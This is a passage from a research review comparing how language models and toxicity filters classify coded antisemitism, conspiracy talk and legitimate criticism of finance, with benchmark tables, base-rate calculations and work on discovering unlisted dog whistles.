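| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, guided prompt, one run | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, guided prompt, vote of 30 runs | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
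| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The comparison was slightly unfair to GPT-3.5, which was trained on comments under news stories but tested on tweets, while the researchers designed the guided prompt using the Indiana collection itself. The result is still useful to a platform with no labeled data, because a prompt takes little work to write and moderators can change it the day their policy changes. They could also skip the voting, since voting over 30 runs improved the score by only 0.01.

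Llama's scores of 0.73 on the earlier tweets and 0.66 on the full collection partly reflect the choice of keywords, which made the earlier version an easier test. Tweets from the search for *ZioNazi* make up 37 percent of the antisemitic tweets in the earlier version but only 24 percent in the later one. Software that flagged every tweet from that search and no others, without analyzing what the tweets said, would score 0.53 on the earlier version and 0.38 on the later one.

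### Mistakes that all eight models made

With the guided prompt, all eight models gave the same wrong answer on 260 tweets. Two of the researchers sorted these tweets by hand.

| Type of tweet | Share of the 260 |
|---|---|
| Offensive tone, language or stereotypes | 28% |
| Quotation or news report | 25% |
| Opinion | 21% |
| Typos and unrelated subjects | 8% |
| Sarcasm | 6% |
| Religion | 6% |

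**Tone and stereotype.** Most of the harmless tweets the models flagged were in this group. One condemned the use of Israeli-made weapons for "genocide" and "ethnic cleansing". All eight models labeled it antisemitic, but Patel and colleagues point out that it uses no antisemitic stereotype and criticizes a state's actions.

Most of the antisemitic tweets that the models missed were quotations or news. One example reports that the French channel France 24 fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people's cause and "exposing Israel's crimes". It is hard to fault the models for missing it, since nothing in the sentence is about Jews. The annotators could open the link and read the thread, while the models had only the text. In some cases a model's explanation included a request for more context, and the researchers agreed that it was needed.

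A Twitter user pretended to be shocked by some news and added, "Next you're gonna tell me that Soros doesn't control all Jews". The tweet then brought up an equally absurd belief about devil-worshipping city dwellers. The user was mocking people who believe such things, and the annotators marked the tweet as harmless.

Llama 70B misclassified the sarcastic tweet about Soros with every prompt that contained the full definition. Without the checks, it interpreted the tweet as a literal claim that Soros controls all Jews and matched this to the IHRA example about Jewish power. With the checks, it identified the irony and exaggeration, but still described the mention of Soros as a common antisemitic stereotype and concluded that the author was spreading it. The sarcasm check helped the model identify the sarcasm but not its target. The researchers categorized this tweet as opinion, so the 6 percent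 figure for sarcasm is probably too low.

Jikeli and colleagues had seen ChatGPT make a similar mistake in 2023. They gave it a message complaining that Fox News had portrayed Soros as a puppet master who uses his money to control the world. ChatGPT correctly identified the stereotypes but classified the complaint itself as antisemitic. Both errors concern economic antisemitism, and in both the model recognized the stereotype but mistook an objection to it for support, as GPT-4 sometimes did with the expert rebuttals that Gligorić and colleagues collected.

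The models flagged some harmless posts because of a typo or a name. In a tweet about an Indian awards campaign, someone typed "kikes" for "likes". Llama 70B's response stated that the post did not target Jews but still classified it as antisemitic because of the word. The models also flagged a post by a fan who was sorry to have missed the night the Los Angeles Dodgers gave out bobblehead dolls of their player Kiké Hernández.

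The 260 tweets are only 3 percent of the 8,555 that all the models answered in the single-run test, and each model made many other mistakes. Errors that eight models share are more likely to come from missing context or a doubtful label, so the list probably underrepresents the models' avoidable errors.

### Definitions and reports of incidents

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested definitions on short reports of events, such as graffiti on a synagogue or threats against Jewish students, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The reports came from databases of antisemitic incidents kept by two advocacy groups, the ADL and the AMCHA Initiative, which covers American campuses.

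Every report in those databases describes an antisemitic incident, so the researchers needed harmless texts for comparison. They listed 12 harmless events, such as a Passover seder and a Jewish folk dance class, and had GPT-4o write news articles about them. The definitions in the prompt were one sentence from Wikipedia and a short description of each type of incident. The table shows how often each model classified a report as antisemitic.

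| Reports | GPT-4o, no definitions | GPT-4o, definitions | Llama, no definitions | Llama, definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMCHA incidents | 93.58% | 93.76% | 99.71% | 99.91% |
| ADL incidents | 97.63% | 90.78% | 98.39% | 98.45% |
| Harmless Jewish events | 0% | 0% | 1.56% | 13.36% |

Definitions did not improve either model's yes-or-no judgment. GPT-4o missed more of the ADL's incidents when given definitions. Llama began to flag more than one in eight of the harmless events, perhaps because a long description of antisemitic acts next to a text about Jews can mislead such a small model.

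GPT-4o's perfect record on harmless events is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was judging articles it had written itself, and the events, such as a dance class, were easy to classify. None of the 12 involved criticism of anyone. A harder test would include a student protest against an investment bank, or an editorial about a rich donor's influence on a university. The researchers also excluded incidents that AMCHA had tagged only for hostility to Israel, because the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration disagree about them.

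GPT-4o did much worse on real news than on invented articles. The researchers collected articles from five student newspapers, and annotators labeled about 225 that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Of these, 19 described an antisemitic incident. With definitions in the prompt, GPT-4o found 10 of the 19. Its precision was 27 percent, so it must also have flagged about 27 of the roughly 205 other articles, or 13 percent. These estimates are rough because there were few incidents, but the false positive rate was clearly higher than the zero measured on invented articles.

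Definitions were more useful for sorting incidents into types. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores on the AMCHA reports. In the last column, the prompt stated that every incident was antisemitic and included a labeled example of each type.

| Type of incident | No definitions | Definitions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical stereotypes | 0.618 | 0.747 | 0.648 |
| Genocidal expression, including swastikas | 0.572 | 0.736 | 0.632 |
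| Denigration | 0.529 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Suppression of speech or assembly | 0.539 | 0.512 | 0.659 |
| Destruction of property | 0.665 | 0.630 | 0.736 |
| Physical assault | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.880 |

Definitions helped most with types of antisemitism that consist mainly of words and symbols. Historical stereotypes are the most relevant type to talk about money, since AMCHA's description of them includes the myth that Jews control the economy. Someone had chalked "Ye was Right" on a campus walkway, referring to antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West. The slogan contains no stereotype, so a reader has to know what West said. GPT-4o labeled the incident only as denigration without definitions, but added historical stereotypes when given them.

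Part of the gain probably came from explaining the labels. The basic prompt listed the types only by name, and "historical" is vague on its own. The added description defined what AMCHA files under that name, which is different from teaching GPT-4o to recognize antisemitism. Descriptions could hurt where the names were already clear. The ADL sorts incidents into harassment, vandalism and assault, and adding definitions lowered GPT-4o's F1 for vandalism from 0.91 to 0.72.

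### Newer models and higher scores

Models from 2025 and 2026 have scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, though on different posts. The first set of scores comes from *Testing Next-Generation AI to Better Detect Antisemitism*, by the Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. The group tested three models on about 450 social media posts, 37 percent of them antisemitic.

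| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra reasoning | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Blue Square Alliance chose the posts, labeled them and wrote the prompt, so the scores measure how well the models followed its rules. It left out replies and posts about very recent events because it wanted posts that make sense on their own. This excluded many of the kinds of posts that the models misjudged in the Indiana test. The group calls the results exploratory and acknowledges that the posts do not represent real social media. It plans to test whether giving the models the surrounding thread, facts about the author and current news improves the scores. Becker, Blatter and Stanevich (2025) likewise argue in *Decoding Antisemitism Online* that the meaning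 of such posts often depends on context and cultural knowledge.

The claimed improvement over older models comes partly from the metric. The group compares its weighted F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.92 with scores of 0.69 to 0.77 from earlier work. Weighted F1 averages a model's scores on antisemitic and harmless posts in proportion to their numbers, and harmless posts are easier to classify. On the earlier Indiana tweets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.73 on the antisemitic class and 0.93 on the harmless class, which gives a weighted F1 of about 0.89, level with Kimi K2.

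F1 for the antisemitic class alone is a better comparison, and the newer models do lead on it. But F1 also depends on the share of antisemitic posts in the test set. If Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors at the same rates on a set with 17 percent antisemitic posts, like the Indiana tweets, its F1 would fall from 0.88 to about 0.81.

The group instructed the models to classify a post as not antisemitic if its wording was truly ambiguous and a reader could reasonably take it either way. This protects people who are only criticizing banks. But good dog whistles can also reasonably be taken either way, so a model that followed the instruction would classify most of them as not antisemitic.

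Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media following the October 7 Attacks*, tested models from 2026 on Facebook and Telegram posts from the three months before and after the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. A graduate student who specialized in antisemitism labeled 803 of the posts. The prompt contained a codebook based on the IHRA definition, with descriptions and examples of 26 types of antisemitism and examples of what not to flag. The table gives results for six of the models when the prompt also named each post's author.

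| Model | Year | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI) | 2025 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2026 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 2026 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The newer models flag fewer posts. Gemma 3 caught nearly every antisemitic post but was wrong about more than a third of those it flagged, and Patel and colleagues had also found that it flagged too much. Gemma 4 31B was wrong about one in seven of the posts it flagged and missed one in five antisemitic posts. Gemma 4 26B missed more than half, so a newer model doesn't necessarily score better. Scores also depend on which posts are tested. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.86 on Blue Square's selection and 0.79 here.

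Wiedemann and Wehrend included the name of each post's author because a newspaper such as the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a German Jewish weekly, often reports on antisemitism and is very unlikely to promote it. The names raised Llama 3.3's precision from 0.68 to 0.72. They made little difference to the 2026 models, which seemed able to recognize from the text alone when a post was reporting on or criticizing antisemitism.

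Identifying the type of antisemitism was harder. The researchers reported scores by type only for gpt-oss 120B, which they chose for its speed. It scored an F1 of 0.74 on claims of secret Jewish power over politics, the media or the economy, the type closest to the Rothschild and *New World Order* codes. It scored 0.16 on the idea that Jews are foreigners who do not belong to the nation, which lies behind *cosmopolitan* and *globalist*. But only six posts in the test expressed that idea, and the two human coders hardly agreed about it.

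Like the Indiana scores, these scores come only from posts selected by keyword. Every post had to contain a form of "Jew", "Israel" or "Zion". In the first rounds of labeling, the researchers also chose half of the posts to cover types of antisemitism that a model had already found. Codes that models miss were therefore less likely to be in the test, so recall is probably lower in practice.

The labels also differ between the studies. The German codebook counts accusations that Israel is committing genocide against Palestinians as antisemitic. Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge that more and more observers consider the accusation justified, but argue that it probably wasn't yet in the months they studied. All eight models in the Indiana test wrongly labeled the tweet about Israeli weapons antisemitic, according to that test's labels, but the same answer would probably have counted as correct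 in the German study.

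## How often do models flag legitimate critics?

The table shows how a hypothetical detector would perform on 10,000 posts if it caught 90 percent of coded posts about banks and wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless ones.

| Share of posts that are coded | Coded posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 17% | 1,530 | 415 | 79% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

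The detector has the same error rates in all three rows, but as in the ten-sentence example, its precision falls sharply when coded posts are rare. The 50 percent row uses the share of coded sentences in Kruk and colleagues' unaided test, and the 17 percent row uses the share of antisemitic tweets in the Indiana collection. The 1 percent row is a guess at the share in ordinary conversation. That is probably too high for conversations about banks, which are mostly about fees, mortgages and interest rates.

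The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

At a base rate of 1 percent, this detector would need a false positive rate of 0.9 percent for half of its flags to be right, and 0.1 percent for nine in ten to be right. A small test cannot show whether a detector is that good. A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless posts has about a 1 in 13 chance of flagging none in a test of 50.

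No published test seems to measure the false positive rate on criticism of finance. In the closest tests, the rate was about 5 percent for critics of COVID-19 policy, and between 1 and 11 percent for the harmless texts in one test of an antisemitism detector.

### The rate depends on which harmless posts

A real detector's false positive rate varies across harmless posts, but the calculation above assumes a single rate. Steffen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on three sets of English texts and found a different rate for each.

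| Texts | Share that were antisemitic | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments like those used in training | 10% | 3% | 0.76 |
| Comments on two new events | 4% | 1% | 0.73 |
| Indiana tweets | 18% | 11% | 0.62 |

The new events were the 2022 World Cup in Qatar and Kanye West's antisemitic remarks. Precision barely dropped on comments about these events, even though the base rate fell by more than half, because the false positive rate fell too. The Berlin project had not used a keyword search, so only about 15 percent of its harmless comments, across three languages, contained a form of "Jew" or "Israel". The rest were easy not to flag. The harmless Indiana tweets were all found by keyword and looked more like the antisemitic ones.

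A moderator who searches for *globalists* or *Rothschild* will get posts like the Indiana tweets. If GPT-3.5 had the same error rates on those posts, and 1 percent of them were coded bigotry, about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. Error rates might be higher in practice, because Steffen and colleagues left out comments that were antisemitic only in the context of their thread, such as "I think you have been told to do this".

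A platform can miss fewer antisemitic comments by wrongly flagging more harmless ones, and vice versa. Steffen and colleagues also trained a model based on BERT, a much smaller language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts. In a set of 1,000 comments, 100 of them antisemitic, it would find 65 of the antisemitic comments and wrongly flag 22 harmless ones. Lowering the score at which it flags a comment would raise these numbers to about 81 and 75. For each additional antisemitic comment it found, it would wrongly flag more than three additional harmless ones.

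### Critics and conspiracy theorists on Telegram

The closest direct evidence on critics comes from arguments about the COVID-19 pandemic. In *What Distinguishes Conspiracy from Critical Narratives?*, Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate conspiracy theories about the pandemic from criticism of the authorities. They listed 2,273 public Telegram channels that opposed the official line and chose 5,000 messages in English and 5,000 in Spanish from them. Annotators labeled each message as conspiratorial or critical.

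A message counted as conspiratorial if it met any of five criteria, including blaming the pandemic or a health policy on a small, malicious group with a hidden plan, denying that the pandemic was real, and claiming that people who mock the theory are part of the plot. A message that attacked mainstream views without suggesting a conspiracy counted as critical. The researchers dropped 767 English messages that were neither.

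One critical message attacks Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky, two senior American health officials, and hospitals that fire unvaccinated staff. A conspiratorial message blames a "private owned WHO", investors like Bill Gates and "very evil beings" whose puppets rule the world's governments. The contrast resembles the one between the Federal Reserve sentences discussed earlier.

The labels don't record bigotry, however. One of the conspiratorial examples is "these globalist scum want it all to happen again", and nobody asked whether the writer meant Jews. The Populists' line about a vast conspiracy against mankind would also count as conspiratorial, though it names no ethnic group. Another of the five criteria covers messages that divide people into those who know the truth and an ignorant, manipulated majority, which an angry critic with no conspiracy theory might also do.

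The collection became the basis of a public competition in 2024, part of the yearly PAN series. *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024* (Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82 teams took part. They trained their systems on 4,000 messages in each language and tested them on the other 1,000. The organizers ranked the teams by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Unlike F1, the MCC counts harmless texts that a detector correctly leaves alone.

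In March 2026, Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues, in *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis*, slightly beat the winning English score.

| System | MCC, English | MCC, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Revilla and colleagues, 2026 | 0.840 | not tested |
| Best competition entry | 0.839 | 0.743 |
| Organizers' baseline, a fine-tuned BERT-type model | 0.796 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek V2, prompted without training examples | 0.784 | 0.668 |
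| Older methods based on word counts, average | 0.708 | 0.581 |

The 2026 system misclassified 72 of the 1,000 English messages. Its F1 scores imply that it wrongly classed about 34 of the 655 critical messages as conspiratorial and missed about 38 of the 345 conspiratorial ones. Its false positive rate of 5 percent and recall of 89 percent are almost the same as those of the hypothetical detector at the start. If only 1 percent of the messages on a platform were conspiratorial, and the other 99 percent were like these critical ones, about 15 percent of the messages it flagged would be conspiratorial.

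Without any training on the messages, DeepSeek V2 did nearly as well as the baseline. It is a 2024 model, so today's models would probably do better, though these scores don't show by how much. Methods that only count words also did fairly well, which suggests that the two kinds of message differ a good deal in vocabulary. Korenčić and colleagues found that the conspiratorial messages contained more words about anger and political violence. A classifier can exploit that difference without following the argument, and it would then tend to misjudge a calm conspiracy theorist or a furious critic, such as someone enraged at the bank that just took their house.

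One team found that replacing names in the messages with general labels such as PERSON improved its classifier. With the names left in, a classifier may learn that messages mentioning Bill Gates are usually conspiratorial and then flag a complaint about his foundation's grants. Replacing names would be risky in talk about finance, because hiding *Soros* and *Rothschild* would protect people who mention them for ordinary reasons but would also hide the words that convey the coded meaning.

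Revilla and colleagues tried to show how names influence a model's verdict. Their system picks out the people, organizations and other important phrases in a message, links them in a network, and classifies the message from the network. It then removes items to see which ones the verdict depends on. On average, it could remove three quarters of them without changing the verdict. A moderator could show the rest to someone who appeals, but the researchers call this part a proof of concept because its estimates of each item's influence are still inaccurate. They haven't tested the system on other datasets, and they warn that the labels are "not a ground truth about legitimate speech".

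Korenčić and colleagues argue that critics mislabeled as conspiracy theorists may feel stigmatized and look for support among actual conspiracy theorists. Earlier research found that contact with conspiracy theorists was the best predictor of who joins their communities. The argument is plausible, but neither the corpus nor the competition tested it. To do so, researchers would have to follow people whose posts a platform had wrongly flagged.

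### What people post in conspiracy forums

Many researchers have avoided judging individual posts by treating everything in a conspiracy forum as a conspiracy theory. Diab, Nefriana and Lin (2024), in *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale*, checked that shortcut by hand-coding 750 posts from three Reddit conspiracy forums. A post counted as a conspiracy theory only if its main claim was a known theory, such as the New World Order, or suggested a secret plan. The writer also had to show some agreement with the claim, so posts debunking a theory did not count.

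They trained BERT-type models on these posts and applied the best one to 12 forums, where it classified only about a third of the posts as conspiratorial. The forums include r/climateskeptics, where a person can doubt official climate science without believing in a secret plan. A model that flagged posts as conspiratorial because they came from these forums, or discussed their usual subjects, would therefore have been wrong about most of them, judging by this classifier's labels.

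The count is rough. The classifier had an AUC of 0.787, so it scored a conspiratorial post higher than a non-conspiratorial one 79 percent of the time. Users or moderators had also deleted nearly four in five of the posts before the researchers could read them. If moderators removed the most extreme posts first, the true share was higher than a third.

Diab and colleagues also compared their classifier with a GPT model. They report that the two have comparable strengths, but that GPT's logical reasoning has "significant flaws." Their subtitle, *False Alarms and Erroneous Connections*, describes the kind of mistake that worries critics of finance. A model makes an erroneous connection if it classifies someone who complains about Goldman Sachs as a conspiracy theorist because conspiracy theorists also complain about the bank.

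### Oversensitive models, then and now

Models also overreact to sensitive subjects in general. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 on statements from three datasets of implicit hate speech and harmless text. It used five styles of prompt, from a plain yes-or-no question to one that required an explanation.

Llama 2 and Mixtral flagged too many texts as hateful on two of the three sets. On Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets from American extremist groups, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. When recall exceeds precision, a model flags more texts than are actually hateful. At 90 percent recall and 50 percent precision, for example, it would flag 1.8 texts for every hateful one in the set. GPT-3.5 was better balanced and leaned slightly toward missing hateful texts.

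Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra flags to harmless texts that combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic. Their example is a news headline, "vandals target black women Maryland home", which contains no hostility. The models did not flag too many harmless texts in the third set, ToxiGen, where such texts tend to have only one of the two, such as a sentence about Muslim migration in the 19th century. The explanation fits these results, but the sets also differ in other ways. For instance, a language model generated ToxiGen's sentences.

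A harmless post about Jewish bankers has the same elements as a coded antisemitic one. For example, "The Rothschilds financed Britain's purchase of its Suez Canal shares in 1875" is a historical fact, but it mentions a Jewish family together with money and a government.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a platform could filter out mistakes by acting only on confident verdicts. On Latent Hatred, the best of three confidence measures gave a wrong answer a lower score than a right one only 64 to 67 percent of the time. A platform that sent only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore miss many false positives.

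In 2026, Wang, Tao and colleagues still described "over-reasoning commonly seen in LLMs" in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, meaning that large language models find hidden malice where there is none. Their detector, FAID, tries to limit this by sending only difficult comments to a large model and leaving obvious ones to a small classifier. On Latent Hatred, FAID was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for GPT-4 prompted with five examples. On SBIC, a set of social media posts, the scores were 82 and 75 percent. These scores count missed hate and false alarms together, and the paper doesn't report how many harmless comments either system flagged.

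The small classifier makes crude mistakes of its own. It flagged a Chinese comment that praised a video game player with a swear word and called the player's moves "sick". For comments whose meaning depends on missing background, FAID has GPT-4 guess the background with the help of a written set of rules. The rules warn against guessing without clues, but they also include two instructions that would be dangerous for critics:

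- Once the model has guessed the context, it should treat the guess as the real context.
- If the context targets "any person, group, or institution" in a mocking or hostile tone, the comment is hate.

Because a bank is an institution, the second rule would count a sarcastic post thanking Wells Fargo for opening accounts in customers' names without asking as hate speech, although the post describes a real scandal. The first rule is worse for ambiguous remarks. If GPT-4 guesses that a remark about international bankers comes from an antisemitic thread, under the rule it must judge the remark as if it did. FAID starts with these rules and revises them during training, so the final version may be less harsh.

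Newer models have shown a milder version of the same tendency on a related task. *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterley and colleagues, 2025) had several models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model Qwen3, score 12 political speeches for populism from 0 to 2. Trained human coders had already scored the same speeches. The models had to judge anti-elite talk, because populism here means presenting politics as a moral struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. Most models scored speeches that should have been near zero too high and strongly populist ones too low, but ranked the speeches in roughly the right order. GPT-5 agreed most closely with the human coders.

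The test measured populism, not bigotry, and used only a dozen speeches from three countries. But if a platform flagged every speech above a fixed score, a model that scores speeches with hardly any populism too high would flag some of them. Setting the cutoff using that model's scores on real speeches, instead of copying the cutoff human coders use, would fix part of the problem.

### Perspective and the people who object

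Toxicity filters make a different mistake. The Perspective scores quoted earlier for antisemitic comments came from a larger test by Steffen and colleagues, who ran the filter on about 57,000 English, German and French comments from the Berlin project. The table shows the median score for "identity attack", the Perspective category that best fits antisemitism, with the number of comments in brackets.

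| | No form of "Jew" or "Israel" | Contains one |
|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 (45,761) | 0.59 (7,769) |
| Antisemitic | 0.49 (969) | 0.64 (2,522) |

Harmless comments that mentioned Jews or Israel had a median score more than 0.4 higher than harmless comments that didn't. Among comments that mentioned them, antisemitic ones scored only 0.05 higher than harmless ones. This is a correlation, but two of the researchers had earlier found that adding such words to German texts raised their scores, so the words themselves are the likely cause.

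If a platform flagged every comment that scored above 0.5, at least half of the 7,769 harmless comments in the right-hand column would be false positives, and at most about 3,000 antisemitic comments would be flagged. Precision would therefore be at most 44 percent. At 0.7, the cutoff that Perspective recommended, the platform would miss about 70 percent of the antisemitic comments.

Perspective can give high scores to comments that argue against hatred. Steffen and colleagues used it to score individual sentences in some English comments. One writer argued that people are equal whatever their religion, and asked "Does the Jews come from another planet?" That sentence scored 0.81, while most of the others scored below 0.2. "Stop evicting and killing Palestinians" scored 0.88. Another comment defended Muslims against the charge that most of them are violent, and the sentence that stated the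 charge in order to reject it scored 0.80. These are selected examples, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

Perspective should rarely flag critics of banks, since a harmless comment without sensitive words typically scores about 0.15. People who discuss antisemitism in finance are more likely to be flagged. Perspective would probably allow "Bankers caused the crash" but might flag "Stop blaming Jews for the crash."

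### Why harmless criticism gets flagged

The evidence points to four causes, and all of them can affect a single post. For example, someone might write that George Soros made a billion dollars in 1992 by betting against the pound and that British taxpayers paid for it, which is a fair summary of a well-known trade.

The best supported cause is association with keywords. A model learns from its training texts that certain names and words often occur in hateful posts, so it scores other posts that contain them higher. The Perspective results show this for "Jew" and "Israel". Patel and colleagues' eight models flagged the misspelled "kikes" for the same reason. *Soros* probably works the same way, since many posts about Soros are conspiracy theories.

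A post can also seem bigoted because of its topic, even if it contains no suspicious words. The headline about vandals is one example, and the forums that Diab and colleagues studied are another. Foreign speculators who get rich at a nation's expense are a common theme of antisemitic propaganda, so a true sentence about Soros and the pound resembles that propaganda. The structural theories of antisemitism discussed earlier deliberately make a similar connection, and a prompt based on them could lead a model to treat the resemblance as proof of antisemitism.

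Without context, a model has to guess. If the post about Soros answers a question about who gained from the fall of the pound, the writer had an obvious reason to name him, but a model given only the post cannot take that into account. FAID's instruction to treat a guess as fact shows how a detector can turn uncertainty into an accusation. Context can also count against the writer, as it would if the post appeared in a thread about which ethnic group ruined Britain.

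The last possible cause is safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive answers. Models trained this way sometimes refuse innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same exaggerated caution in hate speech detection, and Llama 2 and Mixtral behaved consistently with it. But they compared three finished models rather than one model before and after safety training, so they could not show that the training caused the extra flags. Safety training can also make a detector miss hatred. Wang and colleagues note that models sometimes refuse to process a comment because it is obviously malicious.

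Better prompts can reduce some of these errors, as instructions about quotation and sarcasm did for GPT-4 and Llama, but they can't supply the rest of the conversation thread.

### The missing test of financial criticism

No published test set seems to pair coded attacks on bankers with plain criticism of them. Kruk and colleagues excluded *federal reserve* from the congressional sample they gave GPT-4. The Telegram messages include real critics but concern COVID-19 and aren't labeled for bigotry. Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *CONSPIRED*, annotated excerpts from articles on conspiracy websites for habits of thought such as overriding suspicion and the assumption of evil motives. Every excerpt they labeled is conspiratorial, so the collection can't be used to measure how often a model would find the same habits in legitimate criticism. They also note that mainstream political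 rhetoric contains similar reasoning and that some conspiracy theories, such as Watergate, turned out to be true.

A useful test would start with pairs that share a term and differ in whether it is code. The sentences below are invented.

| Term | Ordinary use | Coded use |
|---|---|---|
| Globalists | "Globalists in both parties let our factory move to Mexico." | "The globalists changed their surnames when they got here, and now they own the banks." |
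| Soros | "Soros made a billion betting against the pound, and taxpayers paid for it." | "Soros wants our money worthless, as his people always have." |
| Welfare | "Welfare rules punish anyone who takes a part-time job." | "Welfare buys the inner city its Cadillacs while you work double shifts." |

The sentences in the right-hand column include details that make little sense unless the target is Jewish or Black. For example, whether advocates of free trade changed their surnames is irrelevant to economics. The ordinary sentences should be as angry as the coded ones, because otherwise a model could tell them apart by tone, as the word-counting methods seem to have done with the Telegram messages.

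The harmless examples in a test should also include the texts a detector is most likely to flag by mistake. Some would be true accounts of secret dealing, such as the rigging of Libor. Others would name several Jewish officials because of the offices they held, or quote a slogan about the Rothschilds in order to refute it. The test would also need a third category for sentences like the one about international bankers running the Federal Reserve, which nobody can classify without more information. A model would lose points for flagging those sentences or confidently clearing them.

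Most of the sentences should come from real posts, since invented examples tend to be too clear. The researchers would have to keep the surrounding thread and test each model with and without it. They should base the label on what the thread shows about the post's meaning, not on who wrote it.

The test set would need many harmless posts. Among 3,000 of them, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag about 30, and one with a rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 3. Among 100, both might flag none. The results should also give a separate false positive rate for each term, because a detector could handle *Rothschild* well and have a low average rate while still flagging a third of harmless complaints about globalists.

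## Can models find code words that nobody has listed?

A test made of such pairs would cover only code words that its makers already knew, and new ones keep appearing. Researchers have built systems that search for unlisted terms, but the best either find very few or return them among thousands of wrong guesses. The systems also pick up ordinary phrases that extremists often use, such as *central bank*.

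Lists go out of date because people drop a code once outsiders learn it, and because everyday words acquire hostile meanings without losing their ordinary ones. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, pooled nine published lists of abusive terms and got 21,263 entries. They then looked for words like *snowflake*, which have both harmless and derogatory senses and have shifted between them over time. Only 19 words passed all their filters. Those 19 have 73 harmless senses and 44 derogatory ones, so simply matching the words will often give the wrong result. Trained detectors also go out of date. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the F1 scores of hate speech models fell by more than 10 percent on posts from a different period than their training data.

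Detection means judging whether a given text uses coded language, for example whether a post about cosmopolitans refers to Jews. Discovery means searching a large collection of posts for possible code words and giving a person the list to check. A good detector can tell the cosmopolitan cocktail from the insult, but it might still miss the insult if antisemites shortened it to "cosmos", a hypothetical example from *Making FETCH! Happen*.

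### Hiding four fifths of the known terms

Discovery is hard to score, because nobody has an answer key for terms that nobody knows. Sasse and colleagues get around this by hiding terms that they do know. In their test, called FETCH!, a system receives a collection of posts and a random fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it. It must find the other four fifths. The researchers used three collections:

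- **Reddit:** about 16,000 posts from Silent Signals, each of which GPT-4 had marked as containing a dog whistle
- **Gab:** about 300,000 posts from a social network popular with the far right
- **Twitter:** 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022, of which 1 million contained a term from the 340-term glossary

They scored the systems with a variant of F1 called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, because a person has to read every candidate. With P for precision and R for recall:

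F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Earlier methods did badly. The simplest, Word2Vec, learns which words appear in similar contexts in a collection of text, and lists the words closest to the known terms. Others hide a known term in a sentence and have a language model fill in the blank. Nearly all scored under 5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the best result was 5.9, for Word2Vec on Reddit.

### How EarShot works

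Sasse and colleagues built their own system, EarShot, which works in three steps.

1. A small language model converts every post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. For each post that contains a known term, the system finds the post with the closest numbers, even if the two have no words in common.
3. The system extracts candidate terms from these neighboring posts.

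The researchers tried the third step in two ways. In the direct version, a language model reads each neighboring post and lists any dog whistles in it. In the keyword version, a hate speech classifier or language model first discards posts that seem harmless, and ordinary keyword software picks out the most prominent words in the rest. The table gives the best F0.5 scores.

| Posts | Best earlier method | EarShot, direct | EarShot, keywords |
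|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 14.6 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

On Reddit, the direct version found 56 percent of the hidden terms, and about one in five of its suggestions was right. But GPT-4 had already selected every post in that collection for containing a dog whistle, so the system never had to search through ordinary conversation.

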